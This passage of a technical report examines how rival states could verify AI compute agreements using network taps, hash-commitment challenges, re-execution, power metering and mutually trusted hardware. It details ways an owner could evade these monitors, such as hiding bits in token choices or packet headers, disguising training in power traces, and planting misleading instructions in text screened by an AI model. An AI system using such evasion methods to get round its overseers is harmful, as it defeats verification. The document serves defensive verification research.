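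| Server to server | 50 GB/s per cable, up to 25.6 TB/s leaving a group | Intermediate results, including the updates that chips exchange in training | Possible on optical cables, for 0.2–1.5% |
| Server to storage | Up to 3.2 TB/s per group, but far less on average | Which data and models the chips load, and which models they save | Possible, for about 0.3–0.5%, or more if cable hardware needs replacing |
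| Edge of a group | About 0.1 GB/s | Users' requests, operators' instructions and the answers | Easiest, for under 0.01% |

Taps close to the chips would give the most complete evidence, but they are the hardest to install. A chip's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so there is no cable between them to tap. Within a rack, the cables are often copper, and a copper tap must read the electrical signal and resend it, which adds a delay. On optical cables, a simple splitter can divert 5 or 10% of the light to the tap. Some links have little light to spare, and Cankaya expects that diverting 10% would measurably increase failures across a large data centre.

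In principle, taps on the cables entering and leaving the building would be enough to reveal hidden work. The owner has to send in instructions to start the work and get the results out to use them. If the verifier could account for everything that crossed those cables, the owner could do neither in secret. This assumes that data has no other way in or out of the building and that permitted traffic carries no hidden messages.

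Edge taps also look very cheap. Cankaya priced the parts at $885,000 for a site with 200,000 chips and 100 times the traffic he expected. He compared this with the cost of Colossus 1, a site owned by the AI company xAI, which was about $9.3 billion. The $885,000 leaves out the guards and inspections needed to stop an owner from routing data around the taps. He also had no data on the makeup of real traffic at the edge of an AI data centre, so his figures are best treated as rough estimates.

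### Why taps need samples or fingerprints

A tap that copied 100 GB/s would fill a 1 TB drive every ten seconds, or 8,640 drives a day. At 1 TB/s, it would fill 86,400 drives a day. The cables leaving a single group of 256 chips can carry 25 TB/s, so nobody could keep a full copy of the traffic between servers.

Cankaya suggests recording random samples of the traffic on these cables. Every cable would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one cable at a time to the recording equipment. Recording 0.01% of a group's traffic would produce about 2.6 GB/s, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in six and a half minutes. The owner could not tell which cable was being recorded. Even a small sample can identify a computation, because the long lists of numbers that chips exchange are practically unique to it. He estimates the cost at about $25,000 per group, or $4.9 million for the running case.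 Supply is a bigger problem than cost. The world's AI chips, which he takes to be equivalent to 15 million H100s, would need about 58,600 of these switches, and manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023.

Traffic at the edge is small enough to store in full. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates the volume for chips answering users' questions at full capacity. Each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and each token leaves in its own packet of about 200 bytes. At these rates, the 50,000 chips in the running case would send out 20 GB/s, or about 630 million GB a year. Hard drives to hold a year's data would cost about €11 million, under 1% of the price of the chips.

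The owner would not want to give this archive to a rival, because it contains customers' conversations and trade secrets. Instead, the tap can immediately give the verifier hashes of the traffic, called hash commitments. When the owner later produces data for an audit, the verifier can use these hashes to check that the data are the original. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, whatever the length of the data. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, or in practice find different data with the same hash, so the owner keeps its secrets but cannot change its records later without being detected.

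The two sides have to agree on how much data each hash covers. With one hash per packet, the verifier in the running case would need to store about 100 million GB of hashes a year. It could also discover what users were reading. Each token a language model produces is one of around 200,000 possibilities, so if the rest of the packet were predictable, the verifier could hash every possible packet and see which hash matched. One hash for every 100 packets cuts the storage to 1 million GB a year and makes guessing impractical. One hash for a whole month would cover too much data, since checking it would mean repeating a month of work.

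### Capture and challenge

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds these commitments into a full protocol. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and he asks readers to find its mistakes. The protocol goes like this:

1. A user's request enters a group of chips and the answer leaves over the same cable, mixed with file transfers, maintenance commands and other users' traffic. The tap does not try to separate them.
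2. The tap hashes the contents of each batch of packets. It adds no timestamp, because the last digits of a very precise time could carry a hidden message. Each side notes when the hash arrives.
3. The hashes go to the verifier over a cable that the owner can also read. The owner computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The owner keeps the data, or whatever it needs to reproduce them exactly. It also writes a manifest, a list of what each series of hashes represents.
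5. At any later time, the verifier picks intervals of hashes at random and challenges the owner to account for them.
6. The owner puts the matching data, the manifest entries and the technical details of the computation into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers secured by both parties. The cluster is inside the owner's site, so the data never leave the site.
7. The cluster hashes the data again and compares the results with the commitments. It then repeats the computation and checks it against the rules, for example by confirming that the model is on an approved list.
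8. If the cluster's computers agree with one another, the cluster releases a short result. When there is no problem, this can be as little as a list of the hashes it checked.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The chips send an answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the owner must produce both requests, along with those 150 tokens exactly as the chips sent them, because a single altered character would make the check fail.

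An owner who cannot produce matching data has failed the challenge. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the owner may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the cluster's computers give different results, no result leaves the cluster and the two sides have to find out why. Cankaya leaves the rules for such investigations to negotiators but wants tests beforehand to show which false alarms are common. Otherwise an owner could pass off cheating as a malfunction, or a harmless fault could bring down the agreement.

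Suppose the owner diverts 2,000 of its 50,000 chips to train a forbidden model and sends the finished model out over a tapped cable. The verifier already has the hashes of that traffic. If it challenges one of them, the owner must present a permitted computation that produces exactly those data, which should be impossible unless the owner can disguise the model.

An owner who sends nothing out is harder to catch. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough challenges succeed, the verifier can conclude that the chips had no time left for hidden work. That conclusion holds only if the declared jobs would have kept all 50,000 chips busy. If the jobs needed only 48,000, every challenge could succeed while the other 2,000 chips trained the forbidden model. The verifier would also need to know how much work the chips could have done. Readings of their power use might help.

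### Repeating a computation that never comes out quite the same

Step 7 relies on re-execution, which means rerunning a sample of a declared computation to check whether it gives the claimed result. However, the same AI computation can give slightly different results from run to run.

Some of the variation is deliberate. Chatbots usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability. This is easy to deal with, because the owner can record the seed (the number that starts the random draws) and the checker can use it to repeat them.

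Rounding is harder to deal with. If a chip that keeps only three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, then does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up a huge number of terms, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing at once. The difference is usually too small to matter. Occasionally, though, two tokens are almost tied and the rounding determines which one is picked. The rest of the answer may then differ, because each token depends on the earlier ones.

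One response is to accept small differences and check whether they are plausible. Cankaya's overview describes a 2025 method called DiFR, which runs the recorded answer through the model in one pass instead of generating a new one. A near-tie between two candidate tokens then has no effect on the tokens that follow. He reports that DiFR can detect whether an owner has swapped the declared model for a compressed version, which stores the same numbers with fewer digits.

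But any tolerance lets the owner hide some information by choosing between tokens that would both pass. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rinberg and others that measured how much could be hidden with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model. The model picks each token from 151,936 options, so a completely free choice could carry about 17 bits. With the checks in place and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the owner could hide less than 0.5% of that, or roughly 0.1 bits per token.

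That is a more than 200-fold reduction, but a large site produces many tokens. In the running case, 100 million tokens a second at 0.1 bits each would carry 10 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in about nine days. This worst case assumes that the chips work at full capacity and the owner controls every answer. The hidden channel would be much less useful for secretly answering questions. Cankaya's feasibility study estimates that an efficiently coded token takes 16 to 32 bits, so the channel could carry only about 0.3 to 0.6% of the site's normal output. An owner who diverted 4% of the chips to answering forbidden questions could therefore not get most of the answers out. If the owner used those chips to train a model instead, only one file would have to leave the site.

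The other response is to make the computation exactly repeatable. In his overview, Cankaya argues that this need not slow the chips down if the owner records the type of chip, the exact model, how the chips divided the work, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. He has written a program that imitates a chip's rounding, so the checker does not need the same hardware. He has demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a small model, but has not yet made it efficient. Cankaya and colleagues also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes the results of a much larger, leading commercial model repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. If other companies can do the same, the tolerance could shrink towards zero.

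The machine that repeats the computation may itself be untrustworthy. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya acknowledges the weakness of using the owner's technology to detect the owner's false claims. He proposes isolating the machine and giving it only the inputs. A much simpler computer that the verifier trusts holds the claimed output and compares it with the machine's result. Because the isolated machine never receives the claimed output, it cannot copy it and can pass only by doing the computation correctly.

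Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace both re-execution and the trusted cluster. Such a proof shows that a stated computation gave a stated output without revealing private data. According to Cankaya's overview, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. A thousand such proofs would occupy that chip for more than nine days. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not yet reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips.

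### Hidden messages outside the answers

The owner could also hide information in the way the data travel. Every packet has a header with technical details, some of which the sender can choose freely. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a sender uses port number 5000 to mean 0 and 5001 to mean 1. At 1,000 connections a second, this adds up to about 10 MB a day. The timing and order of packets can carry messages too.

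Cankaya and colleagues propose a tap that also acts as an "active warden", overwriting the free parts of each header with random numbers and sending packets on at fixed intervals. The owner could still cut an answer short at a chosen point and blame a hardware failure, and the position of the break could carry up to 13 bits. At a normal failure rate, though, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day, which could carry only about 1,000 bits in total. They conclude that, with a warden in place, the choice of tokens would be by far the largest remaining channel.

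### Prototypes and existing equipment

Neither Cankaya and colleagues nor Baker and colleagues report a pilot of these taps at a working AI data centre. Cankaya and colleagues built no hardware, but they ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second. The edge of the site in the running example would carry 160 billion bits a second, about 4,000 times as much. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months, with parts adding comparatively little.

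Existing equipment is fast enough, so the gap in speed is probably not the main obstacle. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and similar products handle up to 400 billion bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash data at that rate using 13% of its circuits. In 2020, researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch that could keep up with cables carrying 100 billion bits a second.

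However, the Rice design assumes that a single party trusts the device. Rival states would each suspect the other of tampering with it, and nobody has tested a version that both could accept. Cankaya adds that nobody has built a warden whose functions are fixed in circuitry, which would be harder to subvert than a reprogrammable switch. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating whether optical splitters work at the speeds of current AI networks, but Cankaya reports no results from realistic conditions.

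### What taps would miss

A tap can hash encrypted data, but the trusted cluster cannot check the data without the key. But operators usually decrypt internet traffic before it reaches the chips, and an owner that encrypts its internal traffic normally holds the keys and can store them for later audits. An agreement could treat a withheld key like missing data. Confidential computing is an exception because it hides the keys even from the owner, so an honest owner might be unable to answer a challenge. NVIDIA is extending this kind of encryption to the links between its chips. Cankaya's feasibility study notes that Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt theirs, and suggests leaving tapped links unencrypted. This would give the verifier a readable record from outside the chip, but it would sacrifice some of the protections built into the chip.

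Re-execution can confirm that an approved model gave a certain answer, but not what the answer was for. Text written for a covert influence campaign may look like ordinary advertising. Cankaya regards the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. Software in the trusted cluster could screen the text, perhaps using another AI model, but this requires judgement, and the text might contain instructions designed to mislead the model that reads it. However, the verifier can recheck old records as its software improves, so a cheating owner would have to guess what future software will be able to recognise.

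Optical taps also miss any data that stay on copper cables inside a rack, and they miss more as manufacturers put more chips in each rack. NVIDIA's current design connects 72 chips, and a planned one will connect 576. Cankaya thinks one of the larger racks could train a model comparable to the leading models of early 2026. The 2,000 diverted chips in the running case would fit in four such racks. A tap on the storage cables might reveal that the racks had loaded undeclared data or saved an undeclared model. A tap at the edge might record the instructions and the finished model. Neither would record the training itself, and the edge tap would record nothing if an employee brought the instructions in and carried the model out on a portable drive.

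## What can power and other physical measurements reveal?

Every calculation on a chip uses electricity, whether or not its data cross a tapped cable. The 2,000 diverted chips in the running case would draw power even if an employee carried the finished model out of the building. Baker and colleagues propose using this power draw for "compute accounting", in which the verifier estimates how much computing a data centre did and checks that declared work accounts for nearly all of it. The sensors sit outside the chips, so engineers could add them to existing sites.

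### Balancing the electricity

The verifier predicts how much power the declared work should need, including idle chips and cooling, and compares this with the meter:

unexplained power = measured power − predicted power

Suppose a site's predicted power draw is 6.0 MW and the meter shows 6.6 MW. The unexplained 0.6 MW could run about 860 chips at 700 W each, roughly the maximum for an H100. Servers and cooling also use power, so 1 kW per chip may be more realistic for a whole building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. At that rate, the excess could run about 600 chips.

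Whether the excess is significant depends on the errors in the meter and the prediction. If these are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a 3% error in the meter and a 4% error in the prediction make 5%. An honest site could then show 5.7 to 6.3 MW, so 6.6 MW is clearly too high. With a combined error of 10%, the range is 5.4 to 6.6 MW, so an honest site could produce the same reading. A better meter would not help much, since even a perfect one would only reduce the 5% combined error to 4%.

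At 1 kW per chip, the 50,000 chips in the running case would draw 50 MW. A 5% error would be 2.5 MW, the draw of 2,500 chips, which is more than the 2,000 the owner diverted.

The prediction also has to be based on work that the verifier has confirmed by other means, such as re-execution. If the owner claimed that all 50,000 chips were answering customers' questions while 2,000 of them trained a model, the total power could still match the prediction.

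### How much computing a joule can buy

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the number of operations from the power P(t) and the chip's efficiency e(t), the number of operations it performs per joule:

operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

The difficulty is that e depends on choices that the owner makes and a power meter cannot detect. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much e varies on NVIDIA's A100. Among the operations tested, energy use ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for an operation on 32-bit numbers. Most of the difference comes from the number format, but the values matter too. Even among 16-bit operations, some used 1.10 picojoules and others up to 2.19.

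An owner could do its declared work at the low end of this range, let the verifier allow for the high end, and spend the difference on hidden work. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. Measured against the same capacity, the hidden work can be no larger than the smaller of these two amounts:

- 2.14h + 0.26, the limit set by energy. Each declared operation frees up to 1.09 picojoules, enough for 2.14 hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's background power, which can be anywhere from 60 to 101 W.
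- 2(1 − h), the limit set by time. The hidden work must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, but the chip can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit.

The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. A power meter therefore could not rule out more hidden operations than the chip could perform by doing only 16-bit work for the whole period. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the owner. However, Kimpson and colleagues also ran honest and dishonest jobs that used the same total energy, and the dishonest ones included hidden work equal to up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

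The bound falls if the verifier knows more. If the verifier knew the chip's clock speed, repeating the declared work and measuring its energy use would lower the bound to 0.34. Otherwise the bound stays at about 1, and no method for confirming the clock speed is ready for use. Assuming the hidden job is a realistic AI calculation rather than multiplication by zero lowers the bound to 0.071. Ruling out the background power of a cold, unused chip brings it to 0.059.

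In the running case, 0.059 would correspond to the capacity of 2,950 chips. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and do not offer a formula for a whole site. They used the chip's own energy counter, whereas an external meter would also record losses in power conversion and cooling, which would add to the uncertainty.

### Spare capacity in the declared work

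The verifier could also do its accounts in chip-hours. It would use a power meter only to confirm which chips were active, and then calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1% to around 90%. Suppose the 50,000 chips are active for all 36 million chip-hours of a month, each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and the declared work comes to 6.12 × 10^25 operations. If the best achievable utilisation is 50%, the declared work accounts for 34 million chip-hours, leaving 2 million unexplained, the equivalent of about 2,800 chips running all month. If it is 45%, the same work would need 37.8 million chip-hours, which is more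 than the total, so none are unexplained.

An owner could try to create spare capacity by padding its declared code with pointless instructions, so that a job that needs 46,000 chips appears to need 50,000. To guard against this, the verifier should not rely on the owner's efficiency figure. It can count only the operations that the model requires, and estimate the best achievable utilisation from results on similar jobs or from independent modelling of the hardware. The owner could not then use padding to justify extra chip-hours. Baker and colleagues also propose that the verifier check the code itself, for example by confirming that training code has the standard structure of a training program.

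This reply puts some of the burden on honest owners. To avoid missing hidden work, the verifier has to assume high utilisation, so an honest owner with less skilled engineers will seem to have spare chips. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such owners technical help, which would also reduce their electricity bills. Training programs may also legitimately repeat some calculations, since this can be faster than storing the results, and a verifier that counts the operations the hardware performed has to allow for this.

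Better algorithms are harder to account for. If the owner privately finds a way to do the declared work with 10% fewer chips, the verifier's estimate of the best achievable utilisation will be out of date. Baker and colleagues say the new method might also change the pattern of power use, which the verifier could notice. But they acknowledge that an owner might be able to compress a job while preserving that pattern, and they call for research into whether this is possible.

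The chip's specifications may also be false. A vendor in the owner's country could understate a chip's speed. If the chips were 10% faster than stated, 50,000 of them would do the work of 55,000. The verifier could test them against chips whose performance it knows, or take a sample apart.

### Where to put the meters

The table shows how many meters the running case would need at each level. The price of $1,000 per installed meter is illustrative, because the real price would depend heavily on how the parties secured each one.

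| Position | Meters for 50,000 chips | A 5% error equals | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 50,000 | 0.05 chips | $50 million |
| Each server of 8 chips | 6,250 | 0.4 chips | $6.3 million |
| Each rack of 72 chips | About 695 | 3.6 chips | $0.7 million |
| Whole building | One per incoming supply | 2,500 chips | Far less than the others, even at a much higher price per meter |

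Metering smaller units helps most when the violation is concentrated. If the owner put its 2,000 diverted chips in 28 racks that it had declared idle, the building's total power use would rise by only 4%, but the meters on those racks would show an obvious excess. If it instead diverted 4% of every chip's time, each meter's reading would differ from its expected value by no more than 4%, and a 5% measurement error would hide the violation at every level. Baker and colleagues suggest metering each server's power supply to count active chip-hours, and using cameras and tamper-evident packaging to detect attempts to bypass the meters.

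A building's power meter also does little to help find sites that the owner has not declared. A steady load of 10 MW does not identify a building as an AI data centre, because other large users draw as much. *How to Catch a GPU* also notes that an owner could generate its own power off the grid.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees project, which also proposed the quorum-controlled guarantee processor, has built a prototype for use with a single AI chip. Petrie and Aarne report that it measures power at high resolution from outside the chip. They say power readings in general are hard to falsify without physically altering the equipment and are a useful check on other measurements. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues had described work on an open-source proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most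 of which was the cost of the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers, not as a device that met all their security requirements.

### Telling training from other work

A verifier can also look at the shape of a power trace instead of its total. During training, the chip repeatedly runs the model on some data, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Answering a user's question (inference) involves only the first step. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it shows up as a brief dip in power.

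For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 openly available language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on previously unseen models.

They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after preparing it with examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. The software caught only 48% to 88% of these cases, depending on the model, but adding a rule to detect the dip at each update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training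 by 28% to 69%, so 2,000 diverted chips would do the work of about 600 to 1,400.

Similar software can use the readings that a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from 162 workloads on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised work. This is the broadest evidence that training looks similar on different hardware. However, this method depends on the owner being unable to forge the readings, while an external probe does not.

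All these methods have to recognise training, even in disguises that nobody has thought of yet. The alternative is to record the declared work and treat anything that looks different as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small language model and 23.4 hours of recordings. The software learned only from declared work (an idle chip and a chip answering requests), but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

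The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. A verifier looking for large-scale training could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of chips triggered them at the same time. Even then, an alarm would show only that a chip had done something undeclared, which might be an ordinary scientific calculation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

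The weak point is the recording of declared work, because the owner runs the chip while the verifier records it. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the calibration recordings fell below it. When he added 18 recordings of training to the original 340, making training 5% of the total, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed every stretch of the best-hidden training. The monitor still appeared to work, because it stayed quiet during declared work and caught undisguised training. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recording and then test the monitor with training that closely resembles declared work. The verifier should also record on several days, since a monitor calibrated on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

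The probes in both H200 experiments respond only to changes in current, so they can identify a type of work but cannot measure total power. A verifier that wanted to do both would need another instrument.

Identifying training from a rack's or building's power meter would make the 50,000 probes unnecessary. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their combined power use rises and falls with the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this signal and wrote software that tracks the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

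Of eight disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per step defeated the detection software. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the software would still catch at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise took 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

These figures come from simulated power traces. In the main tests, one large job took 90% of the computing power, and the simulated disguises never cut training's share below 20%. The 2,000 chips in the running case would make up only 4% of the site, so the verifier would probably need a meter on each rack or group of racks. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also trigger the software, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm.

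### Heat, radio emissions and trade secrets

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Measuring the flow and temperature of a site's cooling water could therefore provide a second estimate of the site's power use, which the owner would have to falsify along with the first. But heat builds up and disperses slowly, so this method would be poor at detecting a pattern that repeats every second. Temperature readings could also improve predictions of power use. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of the work varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

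Chips also emit electromagnetic waves at their clock frequency and multiples of it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed. Their bound stays near 1 because they lack this information. They have not tested the idea, and none of the experiments described here used an external heat sensor or an antenna.

More detailed measurements carry a risk for the owner, because a verifier's probe could be used to steal its technology. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical emissions to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. Slower sampling might reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but cutting the rate to about 39,000 hardly changed their accuracy. The owner would still need a way to confirm that the probe recorded no more than the agreed amount.

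## How can both sides trust a device that one of them supplied?

Both sides need to trust the taps, power meters and other instruments used for verification. If the owner supplies a tap, the verifier will worry that it gives false readings, and if the verifier supplies it, the owner will worry that it copies secrets or could sabotage the data centre. Opening the device does not resolve these worries, because a hidden function in a microchip can be extremely small.

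Researchers have proposed two ways around this problem. Petrie and Aarne would build one simple device in the open and let both sides vet it. Cankaya thinks it is close to impossible for rival states to trust the same chip. He would let each side trust only its own chips and use them to check the other side's.

### A processor that both sides can vet

Petrie and Aarne's device is the guarantee processor, a small security processor that would check an AI chip's work against rules that only a quorum can change. If the work complied, the processor would sign a certificate that the owner could show to the verifier without revealing its code or data. The processor could also recompute a random part of each result. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip.

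A guarantee processor would be much easier to examine than an AI chip. It is smaller and simpler, and it does not have to be as fast. Its designers could also publish everything about it without giving away trade secrets, and open designs for similar security processors already exist. But a published design only shows what the factory was supposed to make. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to check whether the factory followed the design.

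One is to scan randomly selected chips and compare them with the design.

Another option is to use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose functions the buyer sets after manufacture. It is a grid of similar logic blocks, and a configuration file determines what each block does and how the blocks connect. Anyone can audit the file, and irregularities should be easier to spot in a regular grid. Someone adding a hardware Trojan at the factory would not know which blocks would do the sensitive work. The parties could also load differently arranged versions of the same program, so that a Trojan in a fixed position would probably miss its target.

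The remaining option is to buy guarantee processors from several makers, run the same program on all of them and compare the results. Engineers already do this in safety-critical equipment to catch random faults. Using three processors allows a majority vote when the results differ.

Suppose the owner of the 50,000 chips in the running case is Chinese and the verifier is American. Each AI chip has one guarantee processor from a Chinese maker, one from an American maker and one from a third country. If the Chinese processor falsely approves a forbidden training run, or the American one falsely reports a violation, the other two outvote it. Whenever the rivals' processors disagree, the third one decides, so both sides have to trust its maker.

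For illustration, the table assumes that each processor independently has a 10% chance of being compromised and that compromised processors work together.

| Rule for approving work | Compromised processors needed for a false approval | Chance of that | Compromised processors needed to block honest work | Chance of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor decides | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
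| All three must approve | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 27.1% |

If each of three processors has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Requiring all three to approve nearly rules out false approvals, but it lets the maker of any one processor stop the owner's chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that adding processors may make this kind of sabotage easier.

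The weak assumption is that the three processors are independent. If all three makers build the same open design, a flaw in that design will be in every processor, and the vote won't catch it. The vote protects only against a change made in one factory. Both sides also have to trust the circuit that counts the votes.

Voting also fails if the owner falsifies the data before they reach the processors, since all three will then give the same wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne would make this harder by putting the guarantee processor directly in the path of data entering and leaving the AI chip, a design they call an interlock. They prefer to put it on the network card, which connects the chip to other servers. Owners can already replace these cards with ones from another maker, as Amazon has done, so this version could be added to existing machines.

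### The case against mutually trusted chips

Cankaya recommends that researchers put much less effort into general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust. His main reason is that nobody can prove a chip has no hidden function. He cites researchers who built a Trojan by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon (its doping). They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so a scan of the chip would match the published design, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

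Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, in which Ilhan and others concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Besides altering the doping, the adversary could hide a function in a block of circuitry licensed from another company, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the finished package. Software updates cannot repair any of these changes.

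Even a fully trustworthy processor would depend on other chips. In a network tap, for example, a complex signal processor has to turn light into ones and zeros before anything can hash them. Cankaya says that securing the supply of such parts takes years and expensive facilities, even for one country's own use.

Petrie and Aarne could answer that a verifier doesn't need proof. A state that rigged guarantee processors would have to rig many of them, and a single discovery could expose it. Cankaya himself reasons similarly, assuming that a cheating party wants to keep its cheating secret and so has to evade every check. But the risk of discovery deters cheating only if the examination has a reasonable chance of finding the change, and altered doping is worrying because the examination may not have that chance.

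### Separate processors and shared glass

In Cankaya's alternative, the only parts that both sides have to trust are simple ones with no logic in them.

The most important of these is the passive optical splitter. Manufacturers make the simplest type by fusing the glass cores of two optical fibres, so that some of the light in one fibre crosses into the other. A splitter needs no electricity and runs no software. Both sides can inspect it with a microscope or cut it open in a laboratory.

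A one-way link, or data diode, has a laser but no light sensor at the sending end, and a sensor but no laser at the receiving end. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, can block reflections. Splitters on either side let the owner watch for any signal travelling the wrong way. The verifier can use such a link to send challenges into the owner's building without giving secrets a way out through it.

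These parts allow a tap built by the verifier to report from inside the owner's data centre:

1. The tap hashes a batch of traffic and sends out the hash as pulses of light.
2. A splitter gives the owner a copy of those pulses to check against its own record of the traffic.
3. The pulses reach a gateway built by the owner, which turns them into an electrical signal and then into new pulses from its own laser. It sends these in batches or at random times. If the tap hid a message in the exact colour or timing of its light, the message stops here.
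4. A second splitter returns a copy of the new pulses to the tap, which checks that the gateway has not changed the hash.
5. The hash travels on to the verifier.

Each side therefore watches the other's device at the point where that device could cheat. The scheme is weakest when the tap detects a false hash in step 4, because the tap can warn the verifier only through the owner's gateway. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the unsolved problems. Digital signatures would help. If the tap signed every hash, the gateway could not alter one without invalidating its signature, and a missing hash would itself be a warning. But the signing key would then be inside a device in the owner's building.

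The tap can still leak a little information through deliberate faults. Cankaya counts one bit for each fault, but the choice of which result to spoil could convey more, about 10 bits for one fault among 1,000 results. He suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many faults are acceptable, and investigate if there are more.

The active warden also needs random numbers to write into packet headers. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to carry messages, and predictable numbers would make connections easier to hijack. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol to which both sides contribute. For example, the owner and the verifier might each secretly choose a number from 0 to 15 and commit to it before either number is revealed. If the numbers are 5 and 14, their sum is 19, and the warden uses the remainder after division by 16, which is 3. As long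 as one side chooses at random, the other cannot steer the result.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware. All traffic passes through the verifier's device, which records commitments to the data. The owner encrypts the traffic before it reaches the device, so the verifier can't use the device to read the data.

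### Trusted clusters

A trusted cluster is a greater risk to the owner than a tap. The tap sends out only hashes, while the cluster processes the owner's models and customers' conversations for the verifier.

In the simplest arrangement, the verifier supplies and seals the computers so that it can rely on their results. The owner controls the room's walls, door and cables so that only the agreed answer can leave. The computers cannot go back to the verifier afterwards because they may still hold secrets.

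The room holding the trusted cluster has to meet a much stricter standard than the rest of the data centre. Suppose 1,000 bits a second could leak out of each. An owner would need about 250 years to smuggle a forbidden 1 TB model out of the data centre, so the verifier could accept that leak. But at the same rate, a verifier's machine inside the trusted cluster could send out a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. Cankaya says even a few bits could matter there. However, the cluster might take up as little as three racks, compared with about 695 for the 50,000 chips, so the owner can guard it very closely.

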